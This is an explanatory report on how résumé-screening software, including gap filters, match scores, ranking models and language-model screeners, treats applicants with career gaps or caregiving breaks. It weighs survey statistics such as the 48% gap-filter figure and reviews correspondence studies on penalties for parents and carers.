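# Automated résumé screening and applicants with career gaps, military service or non-linear careers

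## What does screening software do with a résumé?

Automated résumé screening is the use of software to reject, score or rank job applications before a person reads them, or without a person ever reading them. Employers adopted it to handle the volume of applications. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, a survey report from Rutgers University by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, traces the growth in applications to the 1990s, when online job boards such as Monster.com made applying easier. Employers responded by buying applicant tracking systems, databases they use to store applications and move them through the stages of hiring. Screening software came later, often inside the same product. The volume is still growing, and companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026),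 a summary of research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Automated screening matters most to people with unusual work histories, such as a parent returning after four years at home, a sergeant whose job titles have no civilian equivalent, or a nurse who moved into data work through a series of short contracts. Human recruiters can dislike these histories too. Software may treat them better or worse than a recruiter would, or fail to detect them, depending on which facts it extracts from the résumé and how it is set up to use them.

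### From upload to interview

When an applicant uploads a résumé, a program called a parser extracts employers, job titles, start and end dates, degrees and skills into database fields. Later steps use those fields or the raw text, so they don't correct a date that the parser gets wrong. The software then applies knock-out rules, which are fixed conditions that remove an application regardless of what else it contains, and gives the remaining applications a score or a rank. A recruiter reads the list from the top, phones some of the applicants and invites a few to interview.

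Outsiders rarely see how a working screening system operates. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) uses interviews with two recruiters and a developer to map each step at which information changes form in one such system, at a recruitment firm that finds candidates for client companies. The firm's matching tool extracts features from the job description and the CVs in its database, and removes gendered language. It computes one score for how similar the CV and job description are in meaning, and another from rules applied to the structured fields. It then takes a weighted sum of the two scores, adjusts it for how far the candidate lives from the employer, and passes the top of the list to a recruiter. The recruiter adds people from LinkedIn and other sources, screens candidates by phone, interviews them, and sends a shortlist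 to the client.

This tool does not record the dates or durations of jobs, so it cannot detect a career gap. It does not record the names of employers or universities either. If anything, a varied career gives it more skills and job titles to match. The recruiter and the client can still hold a gap against an applicant later. Three interviews about one product can show how unfair outcomes could arise, but not how often they harm anyone, and other products do read dates. Still, this tool is a counterexample to the common assumption that any automated screen must penalise a career break.

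### Four kinds of screening

**Fixed rules** take a parsed field or an answer on the application form and return pass or fail. Someone at the employer sets them, usually for each vacancy. One rule might reject applicants who have no nursing licence. Another, the gap filter, subtracts the end date of one job from the start date of the next and rejects the application if the result exceeds a limit, often six months. The filter uses only the length of the gap, so it treats gaps the same whether they come from childcare, illness or a misread date.

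**Match scores.** Here the inputs are the résumé and the job posting, and the output is a number for how closely they resemble each other. The vendor writes the formula. The employer influences the result through the wording of the posting, perhaps without realising it. The simplest version is keyword overlap, the share of the posting's terms (J) that also appear in the résumé (R):

overlap = |R ∩ J| / |J|

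Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of numbers, for instance how often each term occurs, and measures the angle between the two lists:

cosine = (r · j) / (‖r‖ × ‖j‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With word counts, the result ranges from 0 (no shared terms) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).

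Suppose a job posting mentions payroll twice, scheduling once and Excel once, while a résumé mentions payroll once, Excel twice and "rostering" once. The résumé contains two of the posting's three terms, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. The cosine compares how often each term appears. With the terms in the order payroll, scheduling, Excel, rostering, the posting is (2, 1, 1, 0) and the résumé is (1, 0, 2, 1). Their dot product is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4 and both lengths are √6, so the cosine is 4/6, also 0.67. If the applicant changes "rostering" to "scheduling", the overlap rises to 1 and the cosine to 5/6, or 0.83, even though the applicant's experience has not changed.

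Newer tools reduce this problem by applying the same cosine formula to embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings, such as "rostering" and "scheduling", get similar lists. Neither method has a term for time, so a pure match score doesn't directly penalize years out of work, though it lowers the scores of people who describe their work in unfamiliar words. Vendors can add a separate rule about recent experience.

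**Learned ranking models** are statistical models that a developer, usually at a vendor, trains on past applicants or employees. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. The developer starts with application materials that people have rated, and an algorithm finds patterns linking the materials to the ratings. The model then uses those patterns to predict how people would have rated a new applicant. The output may be a probability, a rank or a label. The vendor whose data the Stanford researchers studied sends employers one of two labels, "recommend" or "do not recommend".

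How a model treats career gaps depends partly on what it is trained to predict. If it predicts whom past recruiters would have interviewed, and those recruiters passed over people with gaps, a model with access to dates can learn to do the same. This can happen without anyone writing a gap filter, so the software's settings won't show one. A model trained to predict job performance could rate applicants with gaps more favorably if past hires with gaps did well.

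**Language-model screeners.** A large language model can screen résumés from instructions alone, without data on past hires. Gaebler and colleagues built an example using real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, 801 of which had both a résumé and a video interview. For each applicant, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. They asked it for a prose summary, then for scores from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism, fit and an overall recommendation, where 5 meant "definitely hire". As far as they knew, the district itself used no algorithm. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but an employer could build the same pipeline around a current model in an afternoon.

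A vendor or a single recruiter using a chatbot may set up the screener by writing its instructions. If the instructions don't cover career gaps, the weight a gap gets depends on associations the model learned in training, and the employer has no setting that shows that weight.

Commercial products combine these methods. For example, a product can check that an applicant holds a required licence, score how well the résumé matches the job, and then use a language model to summarise the application.

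### When a low rank is a rejection

Software that only sorts applications can leave most of them unread, even though its vendor can truthfully say that it rejects nobody. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads the first 30, nobody reads the other 370 applications (92.5%). The applicant ranked 31st is in the same position as one removed by a knock-out rule, except that the system may still list the application as "under review".

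Ranking can also turn a small penalty into a large drop in position. If a model deducts three points out of 100 for a career gap, and 50 other applicants are less than three points behind, someone who would have ranked 20th now ranks 70th. That would hardly matter if the recruiter read all 400 résumés, but a recruiter who stops at 30 will never see this one.

Recruiters are poorly placed to judge how the software ranks candidates. At the firm that Brännström and colleagues studied, recruiters saw the order of candidates but not their scores, so they could not tell whether the first and thirtieth candidates were far apart or nearly tied. They thought of the tool as a search engine, while its developers thought of it as a ranking system. They also did not know that the tool ignored the job description they had entered whenever the client's own vacancy text was available.

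If a recruiter can't fill the job from the first 30 applications in a ranking, they can read further down, whereas an application that a rule has removed usually stays out of sight. Exclusion by a rule is easier to audit, because an auditor can look up the rule's condition and count the people it excluded. To establish that a ranking shut someone out, the auditor also has to know where the recruiter stopped reading.

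### Measuring unequal outcomes

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. If an employer advances 60 of 100 applicants without a gap and 42 of 100 with one, the rates are 60% and 42%. Dividing the lower by the higher gives the adverse impact ratio:

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, uses a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign. The ratio in this example is below that threshold. However, the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. Selecting 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another gives a ratio of 0.67, which looks worse, but chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

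The choice of cut-off also affects which group a model favours. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only a score of 5 as selection, the model favoured Black and Hispanic applicants over white ones. When they counted 4 and above, it favoured white applicants, and at 3 and above the groups were nearly level. Their estimates were imprecise, but with any score or ranking, the ratio of selection rates between groups depends on the cut-off as well as the model.

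Pooling results across jobs can completely hide a disparity. For example, a tool might recommend 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. The ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is 0.67 in each set of jobs, but 1.0 when the sets are combined, because the tool recommends 100 of 200 applicants from each group. The Stanford researchers found this problem in 4 million real applications to 1,700 postings. The recommendations showed no adverse impact when pooled across the vendor's clients, but a position-by-position analysis showed that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where their group fell below the four-fifths mark.

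New York City requires employers who use certain automated tools to publish these ratios by race and gender. The required audit does not have to include ratios for carers, veterans or career changers.

Unequal selection rates may reflect other differences between the two groups, such as less recent experience on average among people with gaps. Researchers isolate the effect of a single trait with a correspondence study. They write fictitious applications that are alike except for that trait, such as a two-year break, send them to real vacancies and count callbacks, which are positive replies, usually invitations to interview. If 60 of 500 applications without the break and 45 of 500 with it get a callback, the rates are 12% and 9%, so the callback gap is three percentage points and the ratio is 0.75. Because the researchers assigned the break at random, a difference too large for chance must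 come from the break or from what employers infer from it.

Researchers see only the employer's reply, though, not how the decision was made. If no reply comes, they can't tell whether a gap filter removed the application, a model ranked it 200th or a tired recruiter skipped it. In the largest study of US employers before the Stanford work, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies but did not focus on whether software made the decisions. Such a study can show that an employer's whole process penalises a gap, but attributing the penalty to software requires other evidence, such as the employer's settings or logs. Callbacks are also only the first stage of hiring, so they don't show who would have got the job.

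Researchers can instead feed the altered résumés straight into the software. Gaebler and colleagues did this with eight language models, changing names, pronouns and other signals of race and gender. This isolates the model, but an employer's instructions, cut-off and recruiters may all differ from the researchers' version. The test can also miss indirect effects. A program that deletes names before scoring would pass a test that changes only names, but the team found that models could still infer race and gender accurately after names and pronouns were removed. Similarly, if an employer removes a line about raising two children, the dates on either side will still reveal the career break.

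### How many employers use it

Published estimates of the share of employers that use AI in hiring range from under 20% to 90%, mostly because the surveys differed in who was asked and what counted as use.

The closest figures on how many US employers use AI screening come from SHRM, the professional association for human-resources staff, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% said their HR function used AI, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. AI use in HR was more common in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees and 33% of those with fewer than 100. These percentages are approximate, because the results are unweighted and SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. "Recruiting" also covers more than screening. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026), a recap of the same research, lists résumé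 screening and candidate matching among the common uses, alongside writing job postings.

Official statistics cover AI in general and are useful as a check. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by employment, so that large ones count for more, raises the figure to 32%. A different business survey, which the Federal Reserve (2026) compares with the Census data, puts employment-weighted adoption at 78%. Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

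Commercial surveys give far higher figures. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, and WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) adds that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human review. Yet in a Resume Genius poll, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 19% said AI screens out candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said it can advance or reject them with limited human review. MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius both help people write résumés, so they stand to gain when jobseekers fear AI screening. The software vendor iCIMS found that 69% of companies use AI in some capacity in recruitment but only 18% use it broadly, according to Recruiting Headlines' *New Research Finds Candidates Are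 Outpacing Employers in AI Adoption*. Stanford HAI's article says 90% of US employers screen with AI but gives no source.

The most detailed figures on how far adopters let the software judge applicants are old. They come from the Rutgers survey of 233 mostly midsize and large organisations in spring 2023, in which 38% used no AI hiring tool. Among the rest, 46% never used AI to score or rank applicants and 18% did so often or always, so about one in nine of all the organisations surveyed did so routinely. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of New Jersey employers by the same team, found that AI use in hiring "remains modest" and is higher for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones.

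In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used any AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, so the share using it for screening should be no higher than roughly that. British figures are less complete. Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers* cites a 2024 survey by the CIPD, the professional body for HR, in which 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning. According to CharityJob's *AI in recruitment* (2026), the share of charity recruiters who had ever used AI in recruitment rose from 16% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, and initial screening was among the top three uses.

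A reasonable estimate is that roughly a quarter of US employers were using AI somewhere in recruitment at the end of 2025, with a smaller share using it to judge applicants. An applicant's chance of meeting such a tool is probably higher, because the biggest employers use AI most and also receive a great many applications. None of these surveys properly counts simple knock-out rules. A filter that compares two dates needs no AI, so an employer that relies on one can truthfully report that it doesn't use AI.

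## How many employers reject applicants automatically for a gap in employment?

Nobody has a good count. Figures from a single survey in early 2020 imply that roughly 28% of participating companies used a gap filter. Articles often repeat that half of employers use one, but that claim comes from the same survey.

### The 48% figure

In September 2021, Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture published *Hidden Workers*, a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues on why companies complained of labour shortages while millions of people couldn't find the work they wanted. In January and February 2020, a survey firm questioned 2,275 senior executives online for the report, about 760 each in the US, the UK and Germany. All worked at companies with at least 50 employees, and 59% at companies with 1,000 or more. A second survey, in May and June, covered 8,720 people who were, or had recently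 been, out of work or working fewer hours than they could.

The employer survey asked whether the company's recruitment management system, which scores candidates and works alongside an applicant tracking system, used each of twelve criteria to rank applicants or to filter them out. For "middle-skills" jobs, roughly those below graduate level, 48% of respondents said the system filtered out applicants with gaps, which is automatic rejection, and 32% said it used gaps to rank applicants (slides in Fuller, 2021, *Hidden Workers and Workforce Transition*).

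That 48% is not a share of all the companies. Of the executives surveyed, 63% said their company used such a system, and 94% of those users ranked or filtered middle-skills candidates with it. Only executives whose systems ranked or filtered saw the question about criteria. If each group sits inside the one before it, the share of all surveyed companies that filtered on gaps is:

0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48 = 0.28

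In the US, where 75% of companies used such a system, the same calculation gives 34%, assuming those companies filtered at the three-country rate.

Even the 28% figure is uncertain. It is based on what senior executives believed about their software, and many of them had probably never opened its settings. The survey question had no six-month limit, only the example of a "7-month period without work", but the answers were reported as a rule about gaps of more than six months. The executives also weren't asked how many vacancies the filter applied to.

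The percentages in the chart are also suspiciously similar, all falling between 32% and 51% for criteria as different as a criminal record, the right to work and a preference for working alone. Real hiring rules presumably vary more, so some executives may have answered from a general sense that their system filters on most things.

In the worker survey, 30% of workers picked employment gaps as a criterion that kept them from finding work or more hours, second only to years of experience at 36%. But rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, so these answers are largely guesses and can't establish how many employers reject applicants automatically for a gap.

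Accenture also had a stake in the subject, because it advises companies on their workforces and benefits from a finding that hiring is broken and that managers can fix it. It gave the project free staff time and expertise, two of the four lead authors were managing directors in its talent business, and Fuller discloses that he is a paid member of its Luminary Program. These ties don't make the numbers wrong.

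### How 48% became "half of all companies"

The exaggeration began in *Hidden Workers* itself, which describes the result as "almost half the companies surveyed" and omits the restriction to companies whose systems rank or filter applicants. Fuller then left out the other two countries surveyed, saying "half the companies in the United States" in the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce*. He made much the same claim in Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* and WorkingNation's *AI-powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent, creating "hidden workers"*. Career-advice sites still repeat it, including The Interview Guys in *Companies Can't Find Workers They Need… Because They Keep Rejecting Them*.

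In the same survey, 88% of executives at companies with such systems said that the system filters out some high-skilled candidates who could do the job. The Interview Guys also misread this result to mean that the systems exclude nearly nine in ten qualified people. The 88% is a share of executives, including those who answered only "sometimes", and does not show how many candidates the systems filter out.

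The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters* (2021) gave an even larger number, reporting that such systems were stopping 27 million Americans from finding full-time work. Fuller and colleagues did estimate that there were 27.4 million "hidden workers", but they used labour-force statistics, not records of rejected applications. About 17.2 million of these workers had part-time jobs, and only 5.9 million of those were part-time for economic reasons such as slack business. The total also includes people who, according to a model, would work full-time if gender, disability, family income and care duties had no effect.

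Trade writers objected to the coverage for a different reason. The Verge's article, which MyJoyOnline republished, described software "mistakenly rejecting" viable candidates. ERE's *Are Evil ATS Robots Secretly Eating People's Resumes?* replied that employers choose these filters and know their drawbacks, so the rejections are not mistakes. When the software vendor HiringThing asked Raman about this, she largely agreed, saying that the biases people see in hiring technology are often human ones built into it. A gap filter is plainly a case of human bias built into software.

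### Is there anything newer?

There appears to be no later survey of gap filters. A follow-up study of caregivers, *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and Hintermann, 2024), still relied on the 2020 data. Since then, the pandemic has left many more people with employment gaps and employers have bought new software, so the share of employers using these filters could have risen or fallen.

LinkedIn surveyed more than 4,000 hiring managers, and one in five said they reject candidates with career breaks outright, according to LinkedIn's announcement on Onrec. *How LinkedIn Is Working To De-stigmatize Career Breaks* (Ascott, 2022) dates the research to January 2022. The managers were describing their own decisions, so the figure doesn't measure rejection by software, but it does show that some applicants with gaps would be rejected even without automated screening.

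The other source suggests that automatic rejection is much less common. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, November 2025) describes interviews with 25 US recruiters by Enhancv, which sells résumé tools. All 25 used knock-out questions about things like work authorisation, certificates or location, but only two had set their system to reject applicants based on the content of the résumé, HR Gazette reports. Those two used rules such as rejecting any résumé with a match score below 75%. Even if Enhancv had picked the recruiters at random, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

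Differences in wording may partly explain the contrast with the executives' 48%. An executive might say the system "filters" when a recruiter ticks a box to hide some applicants, while Enhancv counted only rejections made without human input. A gap rule can also be a knock-out question, such as whether the applicant has worked in the past six months.

### The claim that nobody reads 75% of résumés

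An even more popular statistic is that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a person sees them. No known study supports it. Assaf (2020), in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, traced the citations from a conference talk to the résumé service TopResume, then to a Forbes article that named no source. Other versions credited Preptel, a company that sold job-search help and closed in August 2013. She found no Preptel study, and she found no rejection rate in an hour of searching the academic literature. CNBC still used the figure in a 2019 headline, citing Preptel, according to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren't Excluding Job Applicants*.

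Assaf concluded that the claim is false, and that these systems sort applications while people do the rejecting. Her search found no support for the number, but that doesn't prove the claim false or show that people read most applications. Knock-out questions do reject people automatically.

Applications can also go unread because there are too many. According to ClearanceJobs' *Recruiters Reveal ATS Doesn't Kill Your Resume, It's Overwhelming Volume* (2026), recruiters told Enhancv that customer-service and remote vacancies often receive more than 1,000 applications within a week. More than half said that applying in the first two or three days greatly improves the chance of being seen, because after that they are busy interviewing the early applicants. A recruiter who stops reading at that point could leave three-quarters of the résumés unread without using any automatic rejection rule.

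### iTutorGroup's age rule

Hard filters are sometimes discovered, and the best-known example concerns age. iTutorGroup hired people in the US to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2023), alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency said the rule turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

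One applicant exposed the age filter by applying twice. The software rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, according to HR Dive. This was in effect a correspondence study with one applicant. It worked because the filter rejected applicants outright and immediately, and because she changed only her birth date. A learned ranking model that lowered scores slightly for age would have been much harder to detect this way.

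The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 per applicant, so no court ruled on the facts. The settlement bars the company from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. It was still in force in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

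The alleged rule didn't need AI, although the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tutoring firm settles US agency's first bias lawsuit involving AI software* presented this as an AI case. The rule only had to compare an applicant's birth date with a cutoff for their sex. An applicant could test for a gap filter in the same way, by changing the dates of a job. The case is evidence that such rules can operate unnoticed for a while, but it doesn't show how common they are.

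### Why filter on gaps at all?

An employer may believe that people with gaps are less likely to be good at the job. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer judges individuals by their group's average because assessing each one takes time and money. The employer need not dislike the group, and its belief about the average may be correct. Fuller describes gap filters this way in SHRM's *Is Your Applicant Tracking System Hurting Your Recruiting Efforts?*, calling them "inferential" because the employer infers a poor work ethic or missing skills from months without a job. In Communications of the ACM, he adds that employers may think skills become outdated quickly, or wonder why nobody in the applicant's network found them work.

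Employers are tempted to reject applicants automatically because reading every résumé takes so much work. Fuller also told the magazine that a large US company's online job posting drew about 120 résumés in 2010 and now draws about 250, while only four to six applicants get a first interview. He told the Harvard Gazette that most companies reward recruiters for hiring quickly and cheaply, and don't check whether the new employee becomes productive or stays.

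How much does a gap filter gain them? Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them with gaps, and the employer is right that fewer of those 200 are qualified:

| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gap | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| With a gap | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 290 | 29% |

The filter raises the share of applicants who are qualified from 29% to 30%, but it rejects 50 of the 290 qualified applicants (17%).

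The filter leaves 200 fewer résumés to read, which saves nearly seven hours at two minutes each. But deleting 200 applications at random would save the same time and lose 58 qualified people on average, only eight more than the filter loses. A recruiter who stops after finding ten qualified people saves almost no time, since that takes about 33 résumés with the filter and 34 without it.

The filter looks better if the groups differ more. If only 5% of applicants with gaps were qualified, it would discard 10 good candidates out of 250 and raise the qualified share from 25% to 30%. The case for a gap filter therefore depends on what share of applicants with gaps are qualified. An employer that already filters can't easily measure that share, because it never interviews anyone with a gap.

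The employer may have little reason to try. In the first example, 240 qualified people remain for perhaps five interviews, so the employer will hardly notice the missing 50. Nearly all the harm falls on those 50 people. *Hidden Workers* argues that filters hurt employers too, which is more plausible for jobs that attract few qualified applicants.

### Several rules at once

Employers rarely stop at one rule. Fuller told WorkingNation that filters "aggregate", so that people who are 80% or 90% of the way to being qualified drop out before anyone assesses them. Suppose an employer applies five rules and each passes 80% of applicants. If the rules act independently, meaning that failing one makes an applicant no more or less likely to fail another, the share that survives all five is:

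0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If each rule rejects only 20% of the applicants who reach it, 1,000 applicants fall to 800 after the first rule, 640 after the second, 512 after the third, 410 after the fourth and 328 after the fifth, a loss of about two-thirds. A sixth rule would bring the loss to 74%, so the 75% claim could be true of a particular vacancy, although nobody has shown it to be typical. The executives' estimates are in a similar range. Four such rules would remove 59% of applicants, and 78% of the executives thought filtering eliminated at least half of middle-skills candidates.

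In practice, screening rules overlap, so the same applicant can fail several of them. Suppose five rules each reject 200 of 1,000 applicants. If they all reject the same 200, 800 remain, but if each rejects a different 200, none do. Overlap therefore reduces the total number of people rejected, but those people fail more rules each. A parent returning to work after four years at home may fail a gap filter, a rule about recent experience and a rule about current software, all because of that one absence. If the employer switched off the gap filter, she would still have to pass the other two rules.

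## How do recruiters and language models treat people who left work to care for family?

Recruiters assess the parents who get past the filters, and their past choices also shape the software trained on those choices. Field experiments show that US employers are far less likely to call back applicants who left work to care for children. There is little evidence on language models, and the most detailed test of how they treat a caregiving gap used models from 2023.

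### Callbacks for parents who stayed at home

*From Opt Out to Blocked Out* (Weisshaar, 2018), a correspondence study, provides the clearest evidence on employers. In 2015 and 2016, Weisshaar sent 3,374 fictitious applications to vacancies in five professional occupations across 50 US cities. All the applicants were parents, and their names signalled whether they were mothers or fathers. Some had worked without a break, while others had been out of work for 18 months because they had been laid off or had quit to look after their children. All had the same skills, experience and number of past jobs.

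| Applicant | Mothers called back | Fathers called back |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Laid off, out for 18 months | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| At home with children for 18 months | 4.9% | 5.4% |

At these rates, an employed mother gets one callback for every six or seven applications, while a stay-at-home mother gets one for every twenty, or 0.32 times the employed mother's rate. Stay-at-home fathers did about as badly. The six groups averaged about 560 applications each, so the differences between mothers and fathers are small enough to be due to chance.

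The laid-off applicants in the study had been out of work for exactly as long as the stay-at-home parents. With mothers and fathers combined, the callback rates were 15.2% for employed applicants, 9.3% for laid-off applicants and 5.1% for stay-at-home parents, Weisshaar writes in The Conversation. Stay-at-home parents fell 10.1 percentage points short of employed parents, while laid-off parents fell 5.9 points short. The remaining 4.2 points must come from the stated reason for the gap, since nothing else differed between these two groups.

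A gap filter could not have caused the 4.2-point difference, because the laid-off and stay-at-home applicants had both been out of work for 18 months. A person or a text-processing program must have reacted to the reason for the gap. A filter could still account for part of the 5.9-point difference, because it would reject both groups. Weisshaar saw only the employers' replies, so the study can't show how much.

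Employers can be choosier where more people compete for each job. Employed mothers and fathers did equally well overall, but for cities with a relatively high job-seeker rate of 7%, Weisshaar's statistical model predicts a callback rate of 15.7% for employed fathers and only 7.9% for employed mothers. Stay-at-home mothers did badly everywhere, and stay-at-home fathers did somewhat worse in the competitive cities. If the pattern still holds, the recent growth in applications per vacancy may be hurting mothers who never stopped working.

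A smaller experiment found a similar penalty in less specialised work. Bryan Tomlin, an economist, and his students sent about 400 résumés from fictional new mothers to employers seeking administrative assistants around Los Angeles, according to his university, CSU Channel Islands (2022). One group had kept working in their field. The other three groups had either stayed at home and said so, left a gap unexplained, or done paid childcare work while raising their own children. Each of the three was about half as likely to get a reply as the mothers who had kept working in their field.

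Surprisingly, the childcare workers did no better than mothers who had stayed at home. They had been in paid work throughout, so a gap filter would have passed them, but they lacked recent office experience.

Tomlin found no sign that explaining the gap made a difference, whereas Weisshaar found that the reason mattered a lot. The two results are compatible because Tomlin had only about 100 résumés per group. At callback rates like Weisshaar's 9% and 5%, groups of that size would have received about nine and five replies, a difference too small to tell from chance.

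### Belgian recruiters rate carers above the unemployed

*Couldn't Care Less?* (D'hert, El Haj and Baert, 2025) asked 260 recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to rate five fictitious candidates each. Some candidates had worked continuously, some had been unemployed, and the rest had been stay-at-home parents or foster carers, or had looked after a sick child, partner or parent. The study also varied the length of the break, the candidate's gender, age and hobbies, and a short statement about availability. It covered nine occupations, from cleaner and truck driver to nurse and software developer.

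Recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they would advise inviting each candidate to an interview. With ratings rescaled to 100, carers who had been away from work for less than a year scored about 8 points lower than people who had worked continuously, while unemployed people scored about 17 points lower than continuous workers. Being away for one to three years lowered the score by a further 5 points, and being away for more than three years lowered it by a further 9. Neither the kind of care nor gender made a significant difference to the ratings. D'hert and colleagues describe carers as 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to be interviewed or hired, but they measured how strongly recruiters agreed with a statement rather than actual interviews or hiring decisions.

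The Belgian recruiters thus preferred carers to the unemployed, while the American employers preferred the unemployed. Other experiments don't resolve this disagreement. According to D'hert and colleagues, one found that the two groups did about equally well, while an earlier study of their own also found that carers did better.

Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. Weisshaar's unemployed applicants had been laid off, which can happen to good workers, while the Belgian profiles gave the reason only as unemployment. The jobs and countries differed too, and the studies were about ten years apart. The Belgian recruiters also knew they were taking part in research, and may have been more generous to people who had cared for a sick parent because there was no real vacancy to fill. However, the results held up when the researchers asked what other recruiters would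 do and when they excluded the participants most prone to socially acceptable answers.

Even so, callbacks are better evidence of what employers do, and the ratings are more useful for finding out why. In the Belgian scenario, a colleague had already screened the applications and confirmed that every candidate met the requirements, so the ratings don't cover initial screening, the stage where software is mostly used.

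### Lost skills, weak commitment or future absence?

Employers might avoid applicants with caregiving gaps for three reasons. They may think the applicant's skills have faded. They may see leaving work for family as a sign of weak commitment. Or they may expect the applicant to keep caregiving and so be absent, inflexible or unwilling to stay late.

Weisshaar's callback rates show that the reason for an 18-month gap matters, at least for professional jobs in the US, so faded skills can't be the whole explanation for how employers treat gaps. In a follow-up survey, people saw two résumés, one from a continuously employed applicant and one from either an unemployed applicant or a stay-at-home parent. They judged both the unemployed applicants and the stay-at-home parents less capable than the employed ones, which fits a worry about rusty skills. But they also judged stay-at-home parents less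 reliable, less deserving of a job and much less committed than unemployed applicants.

Weisshaar attributes this to "ideal worker norms", the expectation that a good employee puts work ahead of everything else and is always available. People who quit to raise children violate this expectation, unlike people who were laid off. Respondents judged stay-at-home fathers more harshly than stay-at-home mothers on some measures, which Weisshaar attributes to the higher expectations fathers face.

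The Belgian recruiters rated each candidate on statements about these worries. The table shows how ratings for candidates with breaks of less than a year differed from those for continuously employed candidates, in points on the rating scale.

| Perception | Carers | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | −0.62 | −1.21 |
| Availability | −1.12 | −1.09 |
| Skills kept up | −0.47 | −1.30 |
| Competence | no clear difference | −0.86 |
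| Leadership, independence and self-confidence | no clear difference | −0.73 |

Availability was the carers' biggest problem, and the only area in which recruiters rated them as low as unemployed candidates. Recruiters thought carers had lost less skill than unemployed people, and saw them as warmer than people who had never taken a break. Recruiters were hardest on people who had cared for their own children. They rated stay-at-home parents 1.45 points below employed candidates on availability, and parents of a sick child 1.57 points below, both lower than unemployed candidates. They rated these parents about the same as unemployed candidates on commitment.

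The recruiters did not know whether the caring had ended, and many seem to have assumed that it hadn't. They may sometimes be right, as D'hert and colleagues note that the 2024 Harvard report on caregivers found that people often have to take a job for financial reasons while they are still caring for someone. *What explains the motherhood penalty in hiring?* (El Haj, 2025) describes a survey of 452 Flemish recruiters that found similar expectations about mothers in general. Recruiters saw mothers as less flexible and more often absent, but mostly did not see fathers this way.

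Researchers disagree about whether parenthood alone still harms applicants. *Is the motherhood penalty a myth*, by Stewart-Williams, describes four experiments by Christopher Petsko and colleagues, with nearly 5,000 participants, that found no penalty for mothers and a small advantage for parents in how people rate workers. This doesn't contradict the callback evidence on caregiving gaps, because every applicant in Weisshaar's study was a parent, including the employed ones, who were called back most often. The penalty in that study was therefore for leaving work.

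If employers penalise career gaps only because they lack information about the applicant, favourable information should reduce the penalty. *Employment Lapses and Subsequent Hiring Disadvantages* (Weisshaar, 2022) tested this in a survey experiment. Favourable information about past performance and social skills essentially removed the penalty for unemployed applicants. Applicants who had left work to care for family remained at a disadvantage even with several kinds of favourable information, which suggests that employers hold a fixed attitude towards them and don't just lack information.

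D'hert and colleagues found that describing carers as flexible, or as good at adapting to rapid change, raised their ratings. Saying that they had few responsibilities outside work did not. The statements helped continuously employed candidates about as much, so the difference in ratings between the two groups stayed about the same. The two teams agree that positive information doesn't close this difference for carers, but they disagree about unemployed candidates, who gained nothing from D'hert's statements. Making a career gap less visible may work better than explaining it. In a British field experiment, *Reducing discrimination against job seekers and without employment gaps*, listing the number of years worked instead of dates raised callbacks.

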